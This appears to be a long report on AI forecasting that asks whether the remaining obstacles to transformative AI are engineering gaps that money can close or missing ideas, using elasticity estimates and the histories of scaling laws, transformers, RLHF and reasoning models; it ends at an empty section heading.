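# Engineering gaps or missing ideas: what stands between current AI and transformative AI, and how far money can shorten the wait

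## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will transform the economy differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what kind of obstacle remains. Some shortfalls of present systems may be engineering gaps, which known methods can reduce as developers add computing power, money and staff. Others may come from missing ideas, in which case no known method reduces them at an affordable price, and there is no progress until someone has a new idea. The question is how to tell which kind of shortfall stands between current AI and AI that would transform the economy, and how far spending can shorten the wait.

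Suppose a wine merchant uses an AI model to match suppliers' invoices with orders. One supplier bills by the case of twelve while the merchant orders by the bottle, so the model flags every invoice from that supplier as an error. A clerk explains the convention, and the model applies it correctly for the rest of the session. A week later, in a new session, it flags that supplier's invoices again.

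Ruth and Daniel, who run the trial, agree on all of this. Ruth expects next year's budget to fix the fault. The developer can train the model on more bookkeeping tasks, give it a longer record of past sessions, and pay programmers to write software that files each correction and retrieves it when needed. Such measures have reduced similar faults before, and they worked better as spending rose. Daniel thinks filing notes is a substitute for learning. After a year of small corrections, a human clerk develops a feel for how the firm does business and can handle cases nobody explained. Daniel knows of no method that turns a handful of corrections into a lasting, general skill without damaging what the model already does well, so he cannot see what the developer would buy with the extra money.

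Ruth and Daniel disagree about how far more resources would fix the failure. Examining the invoice more closely will not settle this, because the failure would look the same whichever of them is right. A useful definition has to make their disagreement testable.

The difference matters for forecasting because known work can be divided and bought. If the fix consists of writing connections to two hundred accounting systems, ten teams can take twenty each, and a firm in a hurry can hire more teams. Nobody can divide a discovery this way, because nobody yet knows what the parts are. Money can pay for more researchers and experiments, which may raise the chance of success in any given year, called the hazard rate. To use made-up numbers, if the hazard rate is 10 per cent, there is an even chance of having the idea within about six and a half years and a 12 per cent chance of waiting more than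 twenty. If a much larger budget raises the rate to 15 per cent, the time to an even chance falls to a little over four years, but there is still a 4 per cent chance of waiting more than twenty. How strongly the real rate responds to money is one of the harder things to estimate.

Research also needs equipment, so the distinction between engineering gaps and missing ideas is somewhat blurred. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes progress in AI software as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and the code, computing power runs the tests, and a shortage of either limits the usefulness of the other. That account fits a field with plenty of untested ideas. Daniel worries that nobody may have thought of the right idea yet, in which case more computing power would only help researchers test the wrong ideas sooner.

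The difference between the two kinds of gap matters more when spending is very large. While budgets are small, either kind can stay open for years. When companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, they should close the engineering gaps fairly quickly, and the arrival date of transformative AI will depend increasingly on any missing ideas. Money alone can bring that date close only if Ruth, rather than Daniel, is right about every essential obstacle.

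### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Either could arrive first, because transformative AI is defined by its effects and AGI by its abilities. A system well short of AGI might automate enough valuable work to transform the economy, and an AGI might be too expensive or too tightly regulated to change much for years.

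People use the term AGI in quite different ways. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses it for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and disclaims any precise definition. The systems of 2026 already qualify on a loose reading of "a range". A model that needs the same explanation every week does not meet the much stricter standard of "nearly all cognitive work". A forecast date for AGI therefore means little until the forecaster specifies a definition.

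Revenue gives a rough sense of the scale of transformative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, at $105 billion in August 2026. If the leading developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of the present world economy in about six years. The paper calls this arithmetic very naive and does not offer it as a forecast. It argues that either the growth slows within those six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

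A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will be reached, usually given as a probability distribution, such as a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2038 and 80 per cent by 2060. The width of the distribution is as informative as its midpoint. A forecaster who shares Ruth's view of every obstacle will tend to give an early and fairly narrow distribution that depends on how fast budgets grow. Someone who suspects that an idea is missing will give a wide distribution with a long late tail, because the idea could be found within a year or take thirty.

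Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run. They discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, while a successor takes over and keeps the overall curve rising. In his view, a missing idea never delays progress for long, because the next idea arrives roughly on schedule. Someone who doubts the schedule can accept every data point on his curve and still expect a long delay. Fisher and Severini's argument has considerable merit, but it goes too far for the narrower dispute about the invoices, because people can measure how a failure rate changes as spending rises.

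### How current systems are made

Ruth's remedies all draw on techniques that developers already use.

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds it passages of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the weights so that the correct fragment would have received a higher probability. It usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct fragment, −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Over trillions of fragments the network learns grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, because all of these improve its predictions. Researchers have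 found that the average penalty falls predictably as they increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power together. Developers can therefore estimate in advance how much a larger training run will improve prediction, but not which new skills the network will gain.

After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass tests. The model attempts the same task many times, the checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that task. The method therefore needs a dependable checker and tasks that the model can already solve some of the time. In programming, developers can buy both fairly easily. It is less clear how they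 could buy a checker for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning makes up most of what people mean by the current paradigm, the field's shared methods and assumptions.

Developers can also use more computing power after training, while the model answers, which is called test-time compute. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or it may produce many answers and have a program select one. The gain can be large. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, fifty independent attempts with a perfect checker have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, chance of producing at least one correct answer. The true figure is lower because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and real checkers are imperfect. Extra attempts don't help if the model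 has no chance of solving the problem.

The last ingredient is the harness, also called scaffolding, which is ordinary software around the model that stores its notes, calls tools such as a calculator or a code runner, and feeds the results back in as new input. A finished model's weights normally stay the same between sessions, which is why the wine merchant's model lost the clerk's explanation. A programmer could have the harness save the clerk's correction and insert it whenever that supplier's name comes up. That would fix the invoice, but Ruth would count it as progress on the underlying fault and Daniel would not. Harnesses also complicate measurement, because a test score depends on both the model and its harness. Better software around the same model can shrink what looks like a missing idea.

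### What abundant resources means in 2026

Computing power has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. One million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But only about half of OpenAI's computing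 power in 2025 went to research and training, while the rest served its users.

Capital is usually measured by the investment of four large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years before (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). That total overstates what reaches the most advanced AI work. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, but they divide it between their leading laboratories, cloud customers and other internal uses (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Purchases can also be delayed, even when the buyer knows what to order. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity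 (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Some of this money depends on continued success. Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments against a little over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The commitments run for years and include minimum payments even if the company doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers pay by usage without multiyear commitments. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better AI. If AI stopped improving because an idea was missing, there could therefore also be less money to search for that idea.

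Research staff are the hardest of the three to count. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, but that figure includes sales, product development and engineering as well as research. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of staff numbers, warns against close comparison between companies because many OpenAI employees hold support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Epoch AI also studied the laboratories' job advertisements and found a rise in openings concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. The number of people looking for new ideas at any one company is therefore well below its headcount, and is probably growing more slowly than its computing. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget,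 according to Epoch AI, but planned to less than double its staff that year.

To judge what kind of gap remains, this report starts with a testable definition and tests it on past advances and stalled programmes, then on the ARC benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests for AI. It then covers estimates of how much extra researchers, computing power and AI labour help, and sorts the obstacles that people name today. With that background, it weighs the forecasters' arguments and turns the result into probabilities.

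## A definition of the difference that can be tested

Ruth and Daniel could both accept the definition of an engineering gap and still disagree about the invoices, because they expect different results from money that nobody has spent yet. They need tests they can apply before anyone has solved the problem.

### Four tests

The most important test is whether any known method, even a clumsy and expensive one, reduces the failure at all. If a developer has found a method that cuts the error rate on invoices from 30 per cent to 24, there is something to spend money on, but there may not be if several serious attempts have left the rate at 30.

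A second test is whether progress can be predicted from the inputs. Suppose one doubling of the training tasks cut the errors from 30 per cent to 24, and another cut them to about 19. Each doubling removes a fifth of the errors, so getting from 30 per cent to 5 should take about eight doublings, or 256 times the original number of tasks. The developer can then estimate what those tasks would cost, though the cost may be prohibitive.

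Another test is whether many people can share the work. Ten teams can divide the accounting connections among themselves, but they would not finish an eighteen-month experiment any sooner than one team would. This test is a better guide to how quickly an obstacle can be removed than to what kind of obstacle it is, so failing it alone should count for little.

The final test is whether someone can specify in advance the steps, the quantities and a way of telling when the work is finished. Ruth can specify all three for software that files the clerk's corrections. Daniel can describe the result he wants, a model with a clerk's feel for the business, but not the steps that would produce it.

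Science policy has a precedent for tests like these. Hill's *three rules for technological fixes* sets out Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson's rules for picking out social problems that research can fix. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge its results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should be improving a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination meets all three rules, but teaching reading doesn't, because the best method depends heavily on the classroom. The rules don't explain where the core comes from. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports Sarewitz and Nelson's point that the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom rather than from basic research. Once that vaccine existed, spending led to much better ones.

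### Resource elasticity

The tests give answers such as "yes", "no" and "partly". Resource elasticity puts a number on the same thing. It is the percentage by which progress speeds up when resources rise by one per cent. If *v* is the speed of progress and *R* the resources, the elasticity for small changes is

ε = (Δ*v*/*v*) ÷ (Δ*R*/*R*).

If the elasticity ε stays constant, speed grows in proportion to *R*^ε. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the budget gives ten times the speed, so work that would have taken ten years takes one. With the same budget increase, the work takes a little over three years at an elasticity of 0.5 and nearly eight at 0.1.

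We can also calculate an elasticity for the search for a missing idea, using the hazard rate instead of speed. If raising the rate from 10 to 15 per cent in the earlier example took ten times the money, the elasticity was about 0.18, so extra money helped only a little.

An obstacle that passes all four tests has an elasticity close to 1, and one that fails them all has an elasticity close to zero. Most real obstacles lie somewhere between, and their elasticity can change suddenly when someone finds a method that works. It can also differ between chips and staff, or between the first million dollars and the last billion, so an elasticity needs a date, a named resource and a range of spending.

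Published results sometimes allow a rough calculation. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports how language models performed on problems from school mathematics competitions. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 0.1 billion parameters (weights) and solved 5.4 per cent of the problems. A version fifteen times larger solved 6.9 per cent. Dividing ln(6.9/5.4) by ln 15 gives about 0.09. This is the elasticity of a score rather than of a speed, but it shows how little the extra size raised the score.

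The team assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of percentage points. On that assumption, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 per cent, about what a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics achieved. Holding the elasticity at 0.09 instead gives about 4 × 10¹⁷. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, so a few points at the bottom of a curve are a poor basis for estimating the exact number. Nobody could have afforded to train a model of either size, and the largest the team tested, GPT-3, had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

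### Arithmetic and reasoning errors around 2020

Those scores come from an episode that is a good case for trying out the tests, because people on several sides published their judgements before they knew the outcome.

In February 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 a story about six frogs on a log. Two leave and three join, and the model's answer for how many were now on the log was seventeen. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) wrote that more data and larger clusters of chips had some value, but that "a more fundamental rethink is required". He also described a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0. Given 1111, it typically returned 1110, although any person would have seen that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbol manipulation used in algebra and ordinary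 computer programs. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) also argued for this approach and expected researchers to spend the next decade on such methods.

Even in 2020, plain addition was near the engineering end. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared several sizes of the model. The 13-billion-parameter version got about half of two-digit sums right and did worse on the other arithmetic. The 175-billion-parameter version got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, so the model was probably attempting the calculation. Making the model bigger, which was a known method, clearly reduced the failure. Anyone could check the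 answers, and different groups could try different remedies.

The gain was less predictable, because most of it came in one jump between the two largest models. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) looked for smooth trends on computer-generated mathematics problems, but left some problem types out of its main charts because their poor results would have dominated.

One remedy was to change how numbers are split up for the model. Models break text into fragments from a fixed vocabulary, which can cut a long number in unpredictable places, and the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) gives this as part of the reason for the errors. *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) found that a model failed to learn five-digit addition when numbers were split this way, and that how the numbers were written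 strongly affected accuracy. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), a version of the older GPT-2 trained to split numbers into digits did well on four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 had failed at, but it still struggled with multiplication.

Later models hardly needed the remedy. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracy of 98.5 to 100 per cent on simple addition for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. None had been trained specifically for arithmetic or had a built-in symbolic component, and three of the four read several digits as one fragment. The obstacle to addition was therefore an engineering gap.

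Multi-step problems looked quite different in 2021, when making models larger barely helped. Extra training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises let a small model match one 130 times larger, but both scored below 6 per cent. Having models write out their steps before answering made them less accurate. Hendrycks's team could define a correct answer exactly, but the only route whose requirements they could estimate was impossible, and they concluded that the field would probably need new algorithmic advances. A careful judge using the four tests would have agreed and classified the problem as a missing idea.

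Two years later OpenAI released GPT-4, which solves 51.8 per cent of the same problems, according to *MathScale* (2024), with far fewer than 10³⁵ parameters. Developers had trained much larger models on more mathematics, and researchers had found that these models, unlike the earlier ones, did better when they wrote out their intermediate steps. This fits with *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), which argues that models most likely cannot multiply long numbers in general without breaking the task into steps, even though two models it tested could confidently give the first digit of 592 × 392. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers later produced the reasoning models.

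After that, progress became easier to predict. *MARGE* (2025), which trains a model on its own attempts at problems, fits the score on 500 of the MATH problems with the formula 53.05 + 2.287 ln *x*, where *x* measures the number of attempts. Each doubling of *x* adds about 1.6 percentage points, until performance levels off. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, a doubling adds about 0.9 points. By 2026 AI had constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

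So multi-step reasoning did need a modest idea, and Hendrycks's team had already tried a version of it on models that were probably too small. Marcus was partly right too, since current systems often hand exact calculations to a code interpreter, a symbolic component outside the network. His broader argument was about robust intelligence, which better arithmetic doesn't settle. But the arithmetic errors went away without the redesign he thought was needed.

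### Kuhn's puzzles and paradigm shifts

Astronomers had a similar argument about the Moon in the eighteenth century. They repeatedly failed to derive its observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. In 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing law correctly. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), uses the case to illustrate his idea of normal science, in which researchers who share a paradigm solve puzzles that arise within it. For Kuhn, a puzzle has an assured solution and rules that limit which solutions count and how people may reach them. He doubts that curing cancer is a puzzle in this sense, because there may be no solution. He compares such problems to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes.

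The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, in Kuhn's account, scientists tend to ignore or explain away results that don't fit their paradigm. If enough troublesome results pile up, they lose confidence in it and a new paradigm may replace it. Kuhn gives no rule for when that point is reached, which limits his account's use in forecasting. Critics also complained that he used the word "paradigm" in many different ways.

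The Moon's motion poses a further difficulty, because no method known before 1750 gave the right answer. The four tests would therefore have pointed to a missing idea, yet the solution left the paradigm intact. Normal science can take decades to produce an insight, so more money won't necessarily solve a problem just because the solution lies within the paradigm.

The same caution applies to a recent version of the distinction. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate evolutions of current methods from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and better decisions in interactive settings. They see broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient for AGI, and expect some of these evolutions to be necessary. Paradigm shifts are more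 dramatic changes, such as completely new network designs or training procedures. The report calls predicting these shifts and their effects "near impossible".

Genewein and colleagues call a topic an evolution largely because a very large and active research community is already working on it at the scale of the leading models. That is some evidence that a solution is near, because researchers prefer problems they expect to solve. But many people can work on a problem before anyone has a method that solves it, so Daniel could accept that continued learning is an evolution and still say that no known technique does what he wants. The four tests are more useful here because they depend on what this research has achieved so far.

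### Objections to drawing a line

People may assign the labels afterwards, calling whatever money solved "engineering" and whatever surprised them "an idea". Kuhn gives good reason to worry about this. He argues that textbooks rewrite the past so that earlier scientists seem to have worked steadily on today's problems, and that even the discoverers misremember. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory of chemistry. In all three, he says he was interested early on in the chemical problems he became famous for solving, but those problems seem to have occurred to him only along with their solutions. The remedy is to count only judgements written down before the outcome, as those of Marcus and Hendrycks's team were. A smaller bias remains, because people are more likely to remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

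The difference is harder to test when an idea works only above a certain scale, because a lack of computing power then looks just like a lack of ideas. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call such advances compute-dependent. In their experiments with small models, the compute-dependent methods they tried performed worse than the baseline at the smaller size and about the same as it at the larger one. They stress that no sharp line separates low from high computing power.

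A partial answer is to test a method at several sizes and see how its advantage changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. At a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much, and the extrapolated gap at the largest scales of 2017 was about 77 times. An advantage growing like that would have been a good reason to buy more chips. But this test doesn't help with a method that fails at every size tried, as writing out steps did in 2021. In that case, a judge can record only that the method fails at scales up to a stated limit.

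Another objection is that if enough computing power can replace an insight, perhaps no idea is ever really missing. Researchers measure this substitution with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the computing the old method needs divided by what the new one needs for the same performance. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of the largest training runs at about four times a year. At that pace, an idea with a gain of 10 saves about twenty months of waiting, and one with a gain of 77 saves a little over three years. Growing from GPT-3 to 10³⁵ parameters would take about forty years even if the number of parameters quadrupled every year, and computing costs would rise even faster. They also note that naive brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess. The objection is correct, but the definition still works if the judge sets a spending limit, such as ten times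 the cost of today's largest training run. An obstacle can then change category because budgets have grown, which is appropriate because the definition is meant to show what money can do.

Many small fixes can also add up to something that people later call one big idea. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growing efficiency of AI training largely to many incremental changes. Gundlach and colleagues removed or swapped individual components and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so a set of changes that should have given a combined 21.7-fold gain gave only 7.9-fold. By their estimate, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from account for 88 per cent of the improvement they could reconstruct up to 2023, counting each doubling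 equally. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends heavily on extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to assume that small fixes will keep adding up.

What later writers call the change makes no difference to forecasting. If small fixes arrive steadily and each reduces the failure, paying for more of them works, so the obstacle is an engineering gap even if every fix took a little insight. Judges should watch whether the total reduction in failure is still growing.

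### Recording the judgement

The distinction is fairly clear near the ends of the scale, provided the judge states a date and a price ceiling. Two careful people should agree about the two hundred accounting systems. They may disagree about cases in the middle, where it is more honest to give a probability than a label.

Judgements can still be useful if people write them down and check them later. A good entry includes a measurable description of the failure, the best known method, how quickly that method improves with spending, a verdict on each test, and a review date. The forecast from Hendrycks's team is easy to score because it included a number and a condition. Marcus's warning that systems without rich internal models will "forever resemble GPT-2" is much harder to score because people can argue indefinitely about what counts as resembling.

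The entry should give the expected wait separately from the kind of obstacle. In 2021 it was reasonable to say that competition mathematics needed "new algorithmic advances", but anyone who took that to mean a wait of decades was badly wrong. With enough old entries, a forecaster could count how many supposed missing ideas were found within two, five or ten years, and use that as a starting point for the hazard rate.

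Before the developer spends next year's budget, Ruth and Daniel could start by setting aside a batch of odd invoices that the clerk has never explained to the model. If errors on those invoices fall steadily as spending rises, Daniel should move towards Ruth's view, but if the model improves only on conventions that someone has written down for it, Ruth should move towards his.

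## How past advances in AI sort under that definition

Past advances are a fair check on the four tests only if we apply the tests using what people knew at the time. Five advances explain much of how current systems work, and they took very different amounts of money and new thinking.

### Deep image recognition and the transformer

In 2011 the best programs in the ImageNet contest, which has a thousand possible labels for each photograph, relied on visual features researchers had designed by hand. The right label was missing from their top five guesses about 26 per cent of the time, down a little over two points from the year before. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) cut that error to about 15 per cent with a network now known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

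A convolutional network like AlexNet slides small grids of weights across the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. In 1989, Yann LeCun's team trained such a network to read handwritten digits. AlexNet had far more weights (60 million), training data (1.2 million labelled photographs) and computing power (five or six days on two graphics cards built for video games). AlexNet's makers also switched off randomly chosen units during training, which kept the network from memorising its examples.

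In 2011, someone who followed convolutional networks could have called image recognition an engineering gap. The method existed, it improved with data and computing power, and a Swiss group had already won smaller image contests by running it on graphics chips. Most vision researchers followed hand-designed features, and would have seen slow progress with no obvious way to speed it up. The first test therefore depends on which methods the judge knows about. Later ideas mattered too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy retrained the 1989 network with modern techniques and cut its errors by 60 per cent without making it any larger.

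Machine translation in 2016 also looked like an engineering gap. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM process a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier words, and they translated better as developers made them bigger. A judge would have forecast steady, expensive improvement. Then Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) produced better translations with much less training compute in *Attention Is All You Need*.

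Their design, the transformer, drops the word-by-word reading. For each fragment of text the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a fragment's query with every fragment's key to get relevance scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all fragments together,

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*,

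where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d*ₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Without the division by √*d*ₖ, the scores can grow so large that training slows to a crawl. A recurrent layer needs fifty steps in sequence to read fifty words, while a transformer layer handles them all at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

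The larger of the two models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. It scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating English to French. The best earlier combination of models had scored 41.3 using about fifty times as much computing. The smaller model trained for twelve hours and still beat the earlier systems it was compared with at translating English to German.

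The tests would have been right about translation, since known methods were reducing the errors. But they would not have predicted the transformer, which shows that a valuable idea can turn up even where nobody thought one was missing.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that prediction loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power. When computing power *C* is the limit and developers divide it well between model size and training, the loss is proportional to *C*^−0.050, so ten times the computing power lowers it by about 11 per cent. The ratio of the network's depth to its width mattered little by comparison.

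Kaplan's team also estimated how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and training text, but got it wrong. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Training adjusts a model's weights in steps that shrink on a preset schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of their models were also too small to show a slight bend in the curve.

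Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion fragments of text. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers still often depart from the rule by training small models on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run.

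Scaling laws pass all four tests. A team can list the training runs in advance, price them and divide them up, and more runs give a better answer. Even so, an early mistake about how much data large models should be trained on lasted two years, during which developers trained several of the world's largest models on only about 300 billion tokens each.

### Human preferences and reasoning models

GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often ignored what a user asked for. Pretraining rewards likely text, and nobody could write a formula for a helpful answer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, had shown that human judgments could stand in for this kind of formula. They gave people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. About 900 such comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

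The method trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. It adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

A 2-point lead in score corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in 2022, using examples and comparisons from about 40 contractors, people preferred answers from a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original with 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

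Before 2017, getting language models to follow instructions was close to a missing idea, because larger models did not reliably do it better and nobody could list the steps of a fix. The idea of training models on human comparisons of their outputs cost little to develop. Companies could then buy more comparisons and divide the work among contractors, so what remained was mostly an engineering gap.

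Reasoning models needed a stronger model to start from. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but kept most of the method private. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the recipe for its R1 model, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The method weights each attempt by subtracting the average mark for that problem from the attempt's mark, then dividing by the standard deviation of the marks. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A negative weight makes similar reasoning less likely. With this method alone, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

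DeepSeek later reported that turning its base model into R1 cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model's final training run. The same reinforcement learning worked much less well on a smaller model, which did better when DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers instead. So the idea was cheap for a laboratory that already had a large, capable model, but might have looked useless to one that didn't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models improved as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining, though each answer costs more to produce.

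### How much came from algorithms, and from which ones

Case histories don't show how much each idea contributed. Ho and colleagues collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on the same standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which each year of research has the same effect as adding parameters and training text. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

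Over nine years, that is a gain of about 22,000-fold. Training budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period, so they account for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth if each doubling counts equally. A different calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added, attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger budgets.

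Ho and colleagues point out that their data do not directly show a 22,000-fold saving. Better algorithms arrived alongside bigger budgets, so their effects are hard to separate. The study covers only pretraining, so it misses preference training and reasoning models.

Gundlach's team rebuilt old designs instead of comparing published scores, then extended their curves for the LSTM and the transformer to 2023 training budgets. At that scale, the switch to the transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain, Hoffmann's better division of the budget between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and the changes that help equally at every size for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold.

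The 22,000 is still 6.5 times that total. If many small fixes supplied all of the difference, they and the 2.6 would make up about 28 per cent of the gain, counting each doubling equally, and the two big changes would make up the other 72 per cent. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a gain of only 7.2 times, or about 20 per cent of the total. The estimates probably differ mainly because their equation gives the transformer nearly the same advantage at every size, while the experiments suggest that the advantage grows with size.

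The exact multipliers are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a total of 6,930 times, apparently from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, though the part that doesn't depend on scale is again 2.6. The two big changes still account for most of the gain when the team varies the difference between the curves' slopes by 25 per cent in either direction.

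Algorithmic progress can look rapid for years without anyone inventing anything, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from it. Suppose a developer trains ever larger versions of a modern transformer that uses only part of its network for each fragment of text. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with the training budget. Measured against an ordinary transformer, its efficiency stays at about double.

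Small improvements may matter more inside companies than in published research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training budgets, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over its sample, while shared algorithms improved efficiency 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability, and the computing needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Private know-how of this kind could easily consist of many small tricks. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3 to 60 times, so relying on any single one is risky.

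### Whether computing power brings ideas forward

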